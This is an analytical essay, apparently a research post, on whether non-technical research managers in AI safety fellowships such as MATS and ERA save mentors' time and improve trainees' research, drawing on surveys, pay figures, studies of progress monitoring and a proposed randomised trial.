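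Other programmes fall in between. CBAI wants someone who understands the research process "from the inside" and can tell a solid plan from a vague one, but accepts experience in policy analysis or consulting. GovAI prefers its London managers to have research experience but doesn't require it, even though they will comment on research plans. When Pivotal Research hired managers for its winter 2025 fellowship, its ideal candidate had significant research expertise in one of the programme's main areas.

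All of these employers are reasoning from experience, and none compares projects run by managers with and without a technical background. The studies of whether supervisors need expertise come from other kinds of work. One can still work out what a manager without a technical background can and can't catch.

Holmes gives the example of discussing a trainee's work simply as "The Project With Alice", and asking about priorities, collaboration and what the trainee is unsure of. Questions like these can improve research even if the manager has no technical knowledge. For example, a trainee might plan to spend two weeks repeating an experiment on five more models. The manager can ask what the trainee would do differently depending on the results. If the answer is "nothing", the experiment probably isn't worth two weeks.

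Suppose a trainee has built a detector that is supposed to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying. In the test data, all the lies are about geography and all the true statements are about history. The manager asks the same question, and this time the trainee has a good answer, which is to write up the detector if it is 95% accurate and try another method if it isn't. The manager accepts the plan, although the detector may only have learned to recognise geography. Someone who has built such detectors would probably ask what else differs between the two sets of statements.

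General questions therefore catch experiments whose results wouldn't matter to the trainee, but are much worse at catching experiments whose results the trainee will misread. A technical background helps with the second kind, though a manager with a plasma physics degree could also miss the geography problem. So the MATS managers seem right if a programme expects its managers to judge experiments, and 80,000 Hours seems right if the mentor reliably does that. The mentor has to see the test data to judge an experiment, and with half an hour a week they may see only the 95% figure.

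### Where the role breaks down

A manager who knows less about a subject than the trainee will be tempted to defer to them. Holmes says that pushing back took conscious effort, and that a manager who is too deferential ultimately fails the trainee. The danger is greatest early in a project, when a lot of support and little criticism can lead a trainee into unproductive work, such as running uninformative experiments.

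Weekly goals can make this worse. If a manager accepts a bad plan and holds the trainee to it, the trainee carries it out faster. The trainee meets every target, so the progress reports look healthy and nobody has an obvious reason to escalate. Without the manager, the trainee might have got stuck sooner and asked the mentor for help.

Even managers who know enough to criticize a project have reasons not to. MATS has senior managers track their teams by trainee feedback, mentor feedback and the completion of milestones. A manager who tells a trainee in week three that their project isn't working risks a lower rating and a late milestone. The trainee may be grateful a year later, but the feedback will already have been collected. Mentor feedback could correct for this if the mentor notices who raised the problem. Pivotal Research warns that its own satisfaction scores are easy to game and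 aren't the same as research impact.

Trainees differ in how much they want a manager to push them. Some at ERA appreciated a hands-off approach, while others wished for more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with. One trainee and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project. Another trainee felt that their manager wasn't very invested in their project, apparently because the two had different worldviews. ERA says neither mismatch did much damage, but it wanted to spot such mismatches earlier.

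Some ERA trainees also complained that the managers were junior. ERA connects this with a feeling that parts of the programme could have been more professional, with urgent last-minute messages and no standard process for approaching possible mentors. Senior managers could have the same faults, and better organisation could fix them without replacing anyone. Lack of expertise is harder to fix. ERA points out that junior managers can have useful expertise in a topic but are less likely to, and that more senior people may not have wanted the job. It had also first advertised the post as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted different applicants.

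A manager is also a poor substitute when a mentor contributes little. Mentors at MATS differ a lot in how much they help trainees form and test hypotheses. MATS runs workshops and seminars on these skills, but Ryan Kidd of MATS said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* in February 2026 that a programme can't make up for the difference between a great mentor and a poor one, although some trainees work it out for themselves. A trainee with an absent mentor will presumably take more research questions to the manager, who is least prepared for that part of supervision.

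MATS has one check that doesn't depend on the manager's opinion. Halfway through the programme, trainees submit a research plan with the threat they want to address, their theory of change and their proposed work. Admission to the extension depends largely on this plan and the mentor's feedback. The check should catch some projects with no good rationale, but only after half of the main programme is over. A plan may also look sound when the experiments behind it aren't. Haimes, who works with another fellowship, had met one or two MATS alumni with very good technical skills who were weaker than expected at testing hypotheses rigorously and analysing the results. One or two cases are weak evidence about a programme with hundreds of alumni, but these are the skills one would expect to suffer if trainees got plenty of help with planning and not enough from experts.

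### Where managers come from

Research managers are scarce too. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want people of this type more than any other, and that it's very hard to find great people managers who also have the necessary research experience. Some employers, such as Google, avoid the problem by splitting the job between a research manager and a people manager. MATS tries to do something similar with its mentors and research managers.

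Pay also suggests that employers are competing for research managers. Pivotal Research offered managers £42,000 a year at its winter 2025 fellowship in London. In 2026, GovAI offered £83,000 to £105,000 in London, and MATS offered £85,000 to £130,000. These organisations have different budgets, so the figures don't show that pay for the same job has doubled. Managers who are good at research also have other options, such as the AI Security Institute, which offered at least £105,000 for its version of the role in 2025. Holmes has since left MATS for the institute.

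Many managers come from research. According to the MATS post, Filan completed a PhD in AI at Berkeley before deciding against a research career, Heninger worked in plasma physics, and Griffin first came to MATS as a trainee. Kidd, a former physicist, told Haimes that people in such roles are often burned-out researchers who may be more outgoing and like working with people.

If a manager would otherwise have done research, the field loses that research. Suppose a manager has six trainees and would have been about as productive as one of them. The trainees then have to get a sixth more done (about 17%) for the field to break even on research output. MATS trainees' own estimate of this increase averages 18%, which Filan calls plausible but not obvious. On those figures the net gain in research is close to zero, and the case for the manager would depend on how much senior time the manager frees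 and on what the trainees do later. With 12 trainees the break-even point falls to about 8%, but each trainee gets less of the manager's attention.

This calculation overstates the research lost when someone like Filan, who had already decided not to do research, becomes a research manager. It fits better for people who would rather do research than manage it. Persuading one of them to switch means losing the research they would have done, unless no organisation had room to supervise them as a researcher.

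Recruiting from outside research avoids that drawback. Holmes came from product management, and MATS invites applications from project managers at technology companies. Kidd told Haimes that the field has no clear way of producing research managers, and that relatively few MATS alumni take up the role. Newcomers from industry would have to learn enough about AI research to recognise a doubtful result, and Kidd thinks technical skills are harder to pick up on the job than operational ones.

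## Structured check-ins and reports to the senior researcher

A research manager who can't judge an experiment can still ask how it is going and tell the mentor. Before autumn 2023, MATS did little of this. It offered trainees optional coaching called Scholar Support, which covered research planning, careers, productivity and communication. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors. Two trainees with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made it hard to notice problems the trainees shared.

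Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 11 of the 60 trainees never booked a coaching session and ten used half of all the hours. Coaches who wait for bookings learn nothing about a trainee who is stuck and doesn't ask for help.

### The autumn 2023 pilot

During the extension phase that autumn, the MATS programme coordinator in London tried holding mandatory weekly individual check-ins with several trainees mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. According to Rocket and colleagues' review of the following round, the coordinator asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether the trainee's use of computing power or need for it had changed, and whether the trainee had any feedback for Perez.

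The check-in questions help a mentor in different ways. A manager can often handle computing needs without involving the mentor. The answer about progress lets the mentor skip the first ten minutes of a meeting. Bottlenecks may need the mentor's expertise, but the mentor learns about them days earlier through the check-in. The question about feedback lets trainees raise complaints they might not make in person.

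Perez said that the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins with trainees, and that he wished the reports had started sooner. MATS then made research management its main form of support for the winter 2023-24 round.

Perez's praise shows that someone other than the mentor can collect information that the mentor finds valuable, but it is less clear whether this saves senior time. Perez may have meant that the notes told him nearly everything he would have learned in a meeting, in which case he could have held fewer meetings. He may also have meant that the notes made the meetings worthwhile, in which case he still needed the meetings and saved little time. His praise does not include an estimate of the hours saved.

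There are other reasons to be cautious about the pilot. Perez helped to run it, and it had no comparison group. His trainees were in the extension and had already spent a main phase on research, so they probably needed less help choosing a direction than a newcomer would. A mentor can replace much of a check-in with a page of notes if its main purpose is to hear about progress, but not if it is to argue about what a graph means.

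### From the trainee to the mentor

Information can go missing at four points on its way to the mentor. First, the trainee decides what to tell the manager, and can't mention a mistake they haven't noticed. Second, the manager has to understand what the trainee says, and tends to remember the parts that made sense. Third, the manager writes a summary. MATS planned to share such summaries with the trainee's consent, and the manager who reported to Perez had trainees edit the text before sending it. Finally, the mentor has to read the report, see what matters in it and act on it.

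The process works well when the trainee knows what is wrong. In winter 2023-24, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones because a manager had passed on trainees' feedback. Another mentor heard through the manager about small doubts and dissatisfactions, and dealt with them at the next meeting. Without the manager, that mentor would probably have noticed them much later or not at all. In both cases the manager needed to be tactful and listen well, but didn't need to know machine learning.

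Reporting to the senior researcher works much worse when the trainee doesn't know that something is wrong. Suppose a trainee wants to find out whether a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The trainee writes 400 tasks in which the model could cheat, and labels half of them as tests. The unlabelled half are set at "Example Corp" and involve an employee called John Doe. A capable model could easily recognise all 400 as tests, so the experiment can't show how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

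At the check-in, the trainee tells the manager that 300 of the 400 tasks are finished, that the model has cheated equally often in both halves, and that the remaining tasks need more computing credit. The manager understands that the work is three-quarters done and arranges the credit. The report to the mentor reads "On track, 300 of 400 tasks complete, no difference so far, computing sorted out". The mentor reads it in 20 seconds and moves on to the next trainee.

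Nobody in this example hid anything or made a reporting error. The mentor would have spotted the problem immediately from the tasks, but the manager had no reason to include them. Asking the trainee to attach one task of each kind would fix this report and take perhaps two minutes of the mentor's time. The check-in could also include a fifth question, asking what the trainee will conclude from each possible result. The trainee would answer that equal cheating means being tested makes no difference to the model. The manager might accept that, but a mentor who read it would have a claim to dispute rather than just a status update.

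Trainees could also write the reports themselves. This would give them practice at keeping a supervisor informed, which they will need in later jobs, and would remove the step in which a manager has to understand the work second-hand. But writing takes time from a ten-week project, and a trainee's report may leave out details a manager would have asked about. A sensible compromise might be for managers to write the early reports and trainees to take over during the extension.

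### Why trainees hide problems

Mentors at MATS help decide who continues to the extension, so a trainee who admits to being lost may reduce their chance of continuing. *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (Kidd, 2022) argues for separating evaluation from support in general. Evaluators, who look for flaws, and supporters, who help fix them, both do their jobs better with more information, but people have good reason to keep unflattering information from an evaluator. They may not seek help if the supporter might pass that information on.

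Kidd proposed supporters, separate from the evaluators, who promise confidentiality except where someone might come to harm, and who advertise that promise. This was partly because Kidd thought a promise by evaluators not to punish honesty would be difficult to enforce convincingly. Even a mentor who means it can't easily forget that a trainee spent three weeks confused. Evaluators who want to help may also lack the skills to do so, and making an exception for one person may compromise their judgment of the others.

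In summer 2023, MATS kept Scholar Support confidential, so coaches did not tell mentors what trainees had told them. By the end of the round, the coaches thought this strict confidentiality might be holding back too much useful information, because mentors would benefit from knowing how their trainees were doing, and coaches could help more if they knew the mentors' goals, particularly when those goals changed during the programme. MATS then began sharing summaries with consent, but did not extend this to the community manager's support.

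Kidd's argument seems strongest for problems that the mentor doesn't need to know about. If a trainee is sleeping badly, a manager or a doctor can help, and telling the mentor achieves little. But if the trainee has never understood the mentor's method, the mentor is the best person to explain it and also the one who will think less of the trainee for not understanding. If the manager tells the mentor nothing, the trainee doesn't get that explanation, but a trainee who expects the manager to report everything has a reason to hide the problem.

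Consent helps less here than it seems to. A trainee who depends on the mentor's endorsement may agree to share everything to avoid looking bad. A mentor who is used to detailed reports may also notice when one is unusually thin. The manager might do better to help the trainee ask the question directly, for example by suggesting that the next meeting begin with a walk through the method. The mentor then gets a question, which is normal in research, instead of a report that the trainee is confused.

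One reader of the summer retrospective suggested giving mentors anonymous figures on how many trainees have each kind of problem. That could work for a cohort of 60, but a mentor with only three trainees could guess which one was struggling.

### When reports become surveillance

One MATS mentor liked getting updates from someone else in case there was anything a trainee "doesn't say directly to me". This helps the mentor, but a trainee might see it as being watched. *What I like about MATS and research management*, written by a MATS staff member, mentions that managers' contact with participants also lets the programme track patterns in their engagement.

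Support and evaluation are therefore not fully separate. In winter 2023-24, MATS chose trainees for the extension based on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades and outside funding. Managers' notes weren't among the criteria, but they went to the mentors who wrote the endorsements, and the managers themselves worked for MATS.

If trainees see the manager as an informant, they will give the manager the same polished account they give the mentor. The mentor then loses the extra information that made the reports worth reading, and trainees lose someone to confide in. The reports may still look fine, since a trainee can answer four questions every week while hiding something.

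This doesn't seem to have happened to everyone. One trainee from that winter said the main benefit of having a manager was having someone to talk to safely about dilemmas and confusions, even though managers were by then reporting to mentors. A programme can make trainees more likely to feel safe talking to managers by telling them at the start what goes into the report, who reads it, and whether it can affect their place. Letting trainees edit the report also helps, though they can then remove the awkward parts.

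### Written research plans

A written milestone lets someone outside the project read the trainee's reasoning in full. Rocket and colleagues describe a 100-point rubric for the plan that MATS trainees submit halfway through the main phase, with 20 points for the threat that the research addresses, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. Ten alumni graded the plans in winter 2023-24, and their median scores were 15, 32 and 32 on the three parts and 76 overall (the medians of the parts needn't add up to the overall median).

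Rocket and colleagues take this as a sign that most trainees can formulate and present a research plan effectively. They may be right, but the rubric gives 60 points for explaining why the research matters and only 40 for what the trainee will do. A plan with full marks for the explanation and half marks for the planned work would score 80, above the median. MATS also asked for plans that follow the SMART model (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). "Run 400 tasks by the end of February and compare the two halves" meets every criterion except possibly relevance, and a grader who hadn't seen the tasks would have no reason to mark it down.

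Alumni have at least done research in the field, so they should catch some errors that a manager from another profession would miss. They are also cheaper than mentors. If one person graded each plan, the ten graders had about six plans each.

Trainees' effort on a milestone depends on what they get for it. In summer 2023, one staff member and seven alumni graded the MATS trainees' plans, and the average was 74. Some trainees neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want to join the extension, and some mentors told trainees to put research first. For the next round, MATS redesigned the plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. A grantmaker from the fund also ran a workshop on how the fund makes decisions. Of 42 trainees who applied to the fund for money for the extension, 30 received it.

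That made the plan worth writing, and it brought in a second reader from outside MATS. However, trainees had help learning what the grantmaker wanted, so a grant is better evidence that a trainee can explain a project than that the project will work.

### Evidence on monitoring progress

Check-ins might also help simply because people work differently when they keep track of what they have done. Psychologists have tested this in many settings, and *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 of these studies, with almost 20,000 participants. Each study randomly assigned some people to a treatment meant to make them monitor their progress towards a goal, and compared them with people who monitored it less or not at all.

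The treatments improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations on average, so the typical person in the treatment group did better than about 66% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). The true effect may be smaller, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.19, or about 58%. Harkin and colleagues think this correction is too large when studies differ as much as these do, and the larger studies alone gave 0.33. Better-designed studies also tended to find smaller effects, so it seems safest to assume a modest benefit.

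Some forms of monitoring worked better than others.

| How participants monitored their progress | Average effect on goal attainment |
|---|---|
| In private, without reporting it | 0.19 |
| Reported to someone | 0.47 |
| In public | 0.55 |
| Without writing it down | 0.29 |
| With a written record | 0.43 |

A weekly conversation that ends in a written report has both useful features. But the evidence compares different studies, and those that asked for reports may have differed in other ways too. Most of the goals in these studies concerned health, such as losing weight, exercising more or lowering blood pressure.

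More worrying for research, participants who tracked their behaviour changed it a lot (0.79), but the effect on the outcome they wanted was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.14). Those who tracked outcomes improved them (0.62) without reliably changing any particular behaviour. A dieter who counts snacks may eat fewer of them and still not lose weight, because weight depends on many other things.

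In a research project, "300 of 400 tasks complete" measures behaviour, and tracking it will probably get the remaining 100 done. The outcome is whether the trainee has learned something. A check-in could ask about that directly, with a question such as "Which explanation did you rule out this week?" The answer then needs to be checked by someone who can tell whether the explanation has really been ruled out.

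### Status meetings in a research group

The closest example from academic research comes from two computer scientists at the University of Maryland. *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) describes how they used to meet each doctoral student once or twice a week, for half an hour or an hour. This stopped working when they went from two or three students each to six or seven. The meetings were too long for a student with little to report and too short for one with a hard technical problem. A struggling student might wait a week for advice and another week before anyone noticed that it hadn't helped.

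A system called SCORE, adapted from a method for managing software teams, replaced the fixed meetings. Three times a week, the whole group meets standing up for 15 minutes, and everyone explains what they have done since the last meeting, what got in the way and what they will do next. Technical discussion is kept for separate meetings, which the student or professor arranges when needed. A senior student doing well might go two weeks without one, while a student with a paper due might have one every day.

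A professor spends 45 minutes a week hearing from the whole group. Meeting six students individually for half an hour each would take three hours, so the group check-ins cut the fixed part of supervision by more than two hours. Some of that time goes back into technical meetings, for which the professors kept large blocks free. Hicks and Foster report spending their time far more effectively, but this doesn't mean they spend less time supervising.

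Thirteen students answered a survey, including eight who remembered the old system. None of the eight rated any aspect of their experience lower under SCORE. The median rating for contact with other students rose by 2.5 points on a five-point scale, and the rating for contact with their adviser rose by half a point even though the weekly meetings had ended. These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny, the students rated the old system from memory, and their own professors surveyed them.

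In SCORE, unlike in the MATS pilot, the senior researchers hear the updates themselves. They can ask questions on the spot, and they may become suspicious at an odd phrase that wouldn't bother a manager. Hicks and Foster considered status reports by email but rejected them as a permanent solution, partly because emails are easy to ignore and make people feel less accountable. A mentor can ignore a manager's weekly report just as easily.

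The system also makes it harder for trainees to hide a lack of progress. Some students avoided their advisers because they were embarrassed by how little they had done, and sometimes got badly stuck as a result. Three meetings a week made this visible within days. The arrangement gave students no confidentiality and relied on a friendly atmosphere, where they could say that nothing had changed since last time and hear that others had bad weeks too. It might be harsher in a ten-week fellowship, where fellows compete for places in an extension.

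### When the goal is wrong

Frequent reporting can make people stick too closely to their plans. One of the Maryland students said weekly goals used to leave a day or two for vague ideas that might lead to a future project, but constant progress reports made this hard. The professors insisted that exploring an idea counted as progress, but the student thought only senior students would dare to report it. The group also tried monthly meetings where everyone presented results, but dropped them because students had to present work that wasn't ready.

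Measuring can even encourage the wrong behaviour. Harkin and colleagues mention one experiment in which people given a meter to monitor their sun exposure spent more time in the sun, used less protection and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps they took a reassuring reading as permission to stay out longer. An "on track" status could similarly lead a trainee to skip a planned check of whether the tasks look realistic.

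Reaching a wrong goal sooner helps only if reaching it reveals the mistake. A trainee trying to speed up a training method that can't be made faster will find that out by trying, so a manager who keeps up the pace saves them weeks. The trainee with 400 unrealistic tasks won't discover the problem by finishing, because "no difference" looks like a result. The next steps are to write it up and design a follow-up experiment based on it, so holding the trainee accountable for progress adds to the wasted work.

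Programmes could reduce this risk by having the mentor approve the goals and the manager track them. If the mentor spent 15 minutes every two weeks looking at each trainee's next goal and some of the raw material behind it, three trainees would take about 23 minutes a week. This would preserve most of the saving in the earlier worked example, where a manager who settled half of the trainees' questions saved the mentor two hours a week.

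## What mentors and trainees reported about research managers

After the pilot with Ethan Perez's trainees, MATS gave most trainees in the winter 2023-24 round a research manager. At the end of the round, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors and trainees what difference the managers had made. Of the 63 trainees, 56 filled out the final survey. Rocket and colleagues don't report how many mentors answered, but dividing the totals by the averages gives about 15 of the 20 to 23 mentors. Some of the mentors who didn't answer had no manager to report on.

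Respondents were asked how many extra productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks because of research management, and by what percentage it had changed the amount they accomplished. They were also asked how large a grant they would have accepted in place of all their meetings with the manager, knowing what they now knew.

| | Mentors | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours, median | 4 | 10 |
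| Extra productive hours, average | 8.9 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, total | 130 | 1,200 |
| More accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| More accomplished, average | 12% | 14% |
| Grant of equal value, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Grant of equal value, average | $5,900 | $1,711 |
| Grant of equal value, total | $88,000 | $95,810 |

The median mentor reported gaining 24 minutes a week, and the median trainee reported gaining an hour. Trainees reported 90% of the hours gained, partly because there were more of them and partly because each gained over twice as much on average. If these answers are roughly right, the managers helped mainly by making trainees more productive, and less by freeing senior time.

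The dollar figures are split much more evenly between mentors and trainees than the hours are, with mentors accounting for almost half of the total. Rocket and colleagues suggest that this is because mentors have better-paid jobs or value their productivity more. Trainees received a stipend of about $1,200 a week, so a trainee could find the manager very helpful and still prefer $1,000. Some people named a grant amount but reported no extra hours, so they must have valued something else, such as emotional support or knowing how a trainee was doing. The hours are therefore the better measure of how much senior time managers free.

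The answers about hours and accomplishments don't fit together well. Ten hours is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, but the median trainee reported accomplishing 10% more, which would take 40 hours at the usual pace. Part of the gap could be real, since a manager who talks a trainee out of a useless experiment increases what gets done without adding hours. For mentors, the gap may come from the wording of the question about accomplishments. If they took it to be about their mentoring, which might take six hours a week, 10% would be six hours over the programme, close to the four they reported.

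### Help that mentors would not have given

Rocket and colleagues also asked whether mentors could have replaced the managers. Trainees estimated how much of the manager's value a mentor could have provided by spending the same amount of extra time with them, and said whether their own mentor would have been willing to spend that time if asked. Only 7%, or about four people, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support than the manager.

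Mentors answered the same two questions. All of them thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Another 36% said they probably would have, and 7% said they almost certainly would have. These percentages are consistent with eight, five and one out of 14 mentors.

For the eight mentors who would probably not have spent the time themselves, the research manager mostly gave trainees help they would otherwise have gone without. This help freed no senior researcher time, which would explain why the median mentor gained so little.

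Mentors described modest time savings. One, who was short of time, could comment on the content of reports and leave the structure to the manager, who knew what MATS expected. Another used the manager mainly to find out how a trainee felt about the project's direction, and thought they would probably have settled on the same direction anyway, but more slowly.

### Manager hours for mentor hours

In *About my Job*, Holmes describes an hour and a half of manager time per trainee each week. At that rate, a manager would spend 45 hours over ten weeks on a mentor's three trainees. If the mentor gained the average of 8.9 hours, the manager would spend about five hours for each hour the mentor gained. If the mentor gained the median of four hours, the manager would spend about 11.

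These ratios are only illustrative. Holmes's figures come from 2025 and mostly from the extension phase, while the mentors' estimates come from the main programme a year earlier. Three trainees is the average for the round. The 45 hours exclude the work that managers do directly for mentors, and including it would make the ratio worse.

The exchange is less favourable than in the earlier worked example. In that model, a saving of 8.9 hours over ten weeks means the manager settled a little under a third of the trainees' questions, rather than half.

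The same 45 hours also helped the trainees, who gained an average of 21 hours each. Three trainees therefore gained 63 hours, and the mentor's 9 hours brought the total to 72. On these figures, a manager creates more productive time than they use, but very little of it is senior time. A programme that wants to get more done could reasonably hire such a manager, but one that only wants to relieve its mentors might find the manager too expensive.

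### Does a manager add a trainee's worth of output?

In its recruitment post, MATS gives trainees' later, higher estimate that having a research manager helped them do 18% more work. Filan multiplies this by six trainees to get 108% of one trainee's output. If the estimate is accurate, a manager with six trainees adds about as much as another trainee would.

The result depends on which survey answer one uses. Using the winter average of 14%, the combined gain across six trainees equals 84% of one trainee's output. The average of 21 productive hours gives a combined gain of 126 hours, or about a third of what one trainee works in ten 40-hour weeks. MATS doesn't report how many people the 18% is based on or the exact question they were asked, so it is hard to say whether managers have improved since that winter.

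A few enthusiastic answers can also raise the average. A trainee commented under the recruitment post that research management had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. Among 56 people, one answer of 100% instead of zero raises the average by almost two percentage points. The average is still the right figure for estimating total output, but it depends heavily on a few people's estimates, which are hard to check.

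The number of trainees per manager varies too. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), by someone who managed six research groups in a programme called MARS, describes a typical contract as five groups with three or four trainees each. A manager with 15 to 20 trainees would add one trainee's output by making each of them only 5% to 7% more productive. The manager would probably know each project less well, though, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 18% by 20.

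A manager also differs from an extra trainee in two ways that the calculation leaves out. An extra trainee needs a mentor, while a manager saves mentors a little time, so a manager is more attractive than the calculation suggests. But an extra trainee may become another researcher, whereas a manager who helps six trainees work faster for ten weeks doesn't add to their number. This matters because MATS staff, replying to a question about the summer 2023 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, said they expected most of the programme's impact to come from trainees' later careers.

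The staff added that some mentors play down research output and encourage trainees to change direction often, to help them develop better research taste. If a manager persuades one of these trainees to finish their current project, the trainee may report getting more done even though the mentor wanted them to move on.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS ran a survey that 123 alumni answered. Of these, 32 attributed the programme's effect on them to greater skill, 30 to a stronger CV, 24 to professional connections, 21 to a reference from their mentor and 13 to one-to-one support from MATS staff. The respondents came from every round since the first, so many had never had a research manager, and the 13 may have been thinking of other staff. Still, it seems that a mentor's reference matters to a good number of careers and that a manager can't easily replace it.

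### When the mentor is less involved

Trainees at ERA compared managers and mentors more directly, and most preferred their mentor by a considerable margin for discussing the substance of their research. This comparison is better evidence than a high rating for either, because even someone who rates everybody generously can prefer one person to another. But some trainees said their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, and some got the most out of informal conversations with managers about their field.

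ERA thought the value of a manager probably depended on how involved and available the mentor was, how well the manager knew the research area, and how much support the trainee felt they needed. The MATS comments fit this. One trainee's mentor knew the project only at a high level, but the trainee got enough guidance from another trainee and the research manager. An experienced researcher working alone thought the manager had helped with ideas for the research plan but the meetings were otherwise not a great use of time.

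The pattern appeared again in the extension phase, from April to July 2024. MATS found that trainees benefited more from research management during the extension than during the main programme, and thought this was largely because mentors were less engaged and trainees had to work more independently. Some of the less experienced trainees didn't know how to use a manager, and others wanted managers to reach out more so that nobody was overlooked. Of the 36 trainees in the extension, 16 answered a survey near the end and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months later.

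So managers seem most appreciated where mentors do the least. Those mentors are also the least likely to notice when a manager gives a wrong answer, and a grateful trainee may not notice either.

Some of the help that absent mentors fail to give, such as introductions, doesn't require much expertise. During the extension, several trainees were building on a former trainee's project but hadn't been in touch with that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. To make the introduction, a manager would only need to remember who had worked on what. MATS thought that managers could do this for projects they had managed themselves, though it would be difficult across whole cohorts.

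When Rocket and colleagues asked which skills managers could develop, six of the 15 mentors who had a manager (40%) suggested more research experience. They weren't necessarily unhappy with their managers. All but one wanted to keep the same manager, and that mentor's manager had left the role. Mentors are best placed to judge a manager's research advice, so I would give this answer more weight than the ratings if the sample were larger.

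MATS responded by planning to make research experience a key factor in hiring managers for the next round. But its 2026 advertisement doesn't require technical research experience, so the survey's clearest criticism of managers may have had little lasting effect on whom MATS will consider.

### How far to trust the answers

Every estimate of hours gained requires a guess about how the work would have gone without a research manager, over ten weeks in a trainee's case. People who had several sources of help also have to judge how much each one contributed. For example, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a 2025 trainee who says that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows together made them focus on showing their work to people at leading AI companies. It would be hard to say how much of that was due to the manager.

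MATS took its question about grants from productivity coach Lynette Bye's review of her own work in 2020. Her clients reported gaining an average of 25 productive hours a month, which would be nearly 60 hours over ten weeks. They had sought out a coach, so they may really have gained more than MATS trainees did. But Bye had already warned in *Impact Report for Effective Altruism Coaching* that such figures probably only roughly match objective output, because of biases in self-reports and uncertainty about what would have happened without coaching.

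Courtesy may have raised the MATS figures too. Trainees had spent ten weeks with managers who were often kind to them, and MATS, which employed the managers, also decided which of the fifty trainees who applied for the extension could join it. Even trainees who didn't fear punishment might have answered generously, since most people are reluctant to tell a helpful person's employer that the help was worth nothing.

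When asked how likely they were to recommend research management, trainees gave an average of 7.9 out of 10 and mentors gave 7.7. Such ratings are often less positive than they look. The net promoter score, a common summary of them, is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. The mentors' score was +7, which among about 15 people means one more answer of 9 or 10 than of 6 or lower. The trainees' score was +23, compared with +74 for MATS as a whole.

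Missing answers could change the trainees' average less than the mentors'. If the seven trainees who didn't fill out the survey had all gained nothing, the average would fall from 21 hours to 19. But if six of the missing mentors had managers and gained nothing, the mentors' average would drop from nearly nine hours to about six. ERA's survey was anonymous and most trainees answered it, though ERA warns that the more critical ones may have been less inclined to respond.

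The closest thing to a comparison group is the summer 2023 round, when MATS offered optional coaching instead of research management. Trainees who attended at least one session rated the coaching 7.9 out of 10, the same as research management later received. Their median gain was eight productive hours over eight weeks, or one hour a week, which also matches research management. The median value they put on the coaching was $750. The average was $3,705, which included one trainee's valuation of $40,000.

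The equal average ratings are only weak evidence that managers were not much better than coaches, because the two groups of trainees differed. Only people who wanted coaching attended it, while nearly everyone had a manager the next winter, including those who would never have booked a coaching session. Reaching the same average with less eager participants could be an improvement. The averages would also match if trainees tend to give friendly staff an 8 whatever the staff do.

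None of the surveys measured the quality of the research. The trainee with 400 unrealistic tasks would truthfully report getting more done and probably recommend the manager. The mentor might do the same because they had fewer interruptions.

### A trial that could do better

A randomised trial could compare mentors with and without research managers. MATS would have to assign managers by mentor, because a mentor whose trainees were split between the two groups could use the time saved on one trainee to help another. In the comparison group, trainees could send their mentor written answers to the usual check-in questions each week, so the trial would measure what a manager adds beyond written check-ins. These trainees would still have basic support, through a community manager and help with logistics.

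In a few randomly chosen weeks, mentors would log all the time they spent on trainees, including messages, reading and briefing the manager. They would also note what they did with any time left over. Comparing two groups would then give a measured estimate of the hours gained instead of a guess, and the notes would show whether those hours went into research.

Measuring research quality is harder. The mid-programme research plans already have grades, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are names for these plans) found little correlation between the grades and other measures of success. The correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive rounds. The correlation with whether a trainee later published anything was between −0.03 and 0.08.

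Mentors' ratings also have drawbacks. MATS (2026) found that mentors' scores for different abilities mostly move together, with a single factor explaining 60% to 70% of the variation. A mentor who likes a trainee's work seems to rate the trainee highly on everything, so the ratings might not show that someone had become more productive but worse at interpreting results. Mentors would also know whether they had a manager, which could bias their ratings.

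It would be better to have experienced researchers read the drafts and some of the raw data without knowing which group a project belonged to. They could record any errors that would change a paper's conclusion and any experiments that couldn't have answered the question they were meant to answer. With 120 projects, one per trainee, and two readers spending four hours on each, this would take 960 hours of senior time, over seven times what the winter mentors reported gaining in total. Reading a random third of the projects would take 320 hours.

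The trial would also have to run for some time. Suppose managers improve research quality by 0.4 standard deviations, the average effect Harkin and colleagues found for monitoring progress. An 80% chance of detecting this would take about 200 trainees if their results were independent. Trainees who share a mentor probably do similarly well, which might raise the number to 275, assuming three trainees per mentor and a correlation of 0.2 between their results. With 120 trainees a round and three rounds a year, MATS could finish in about a year. An effect half as large would take several years to detect. These estimates apply if every project is read, so reading fewer projects to save time would make the trial longer.

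A small trial could find no difference in quality even if managers do harm. The people running a trial should decide beforehand how large a loss of quality they would accept in return for the time saved, and check whether the results rule out a larger one.

MATS could study the value of managers' research experience by randomly assigning trainees to managers with and without it, so every trainee would still have a manager. However, 120 trainees with six to a manager means only 20 managers. With ten of each kind, one exceptionally good manager could change the result, so this study would also need several rounds.

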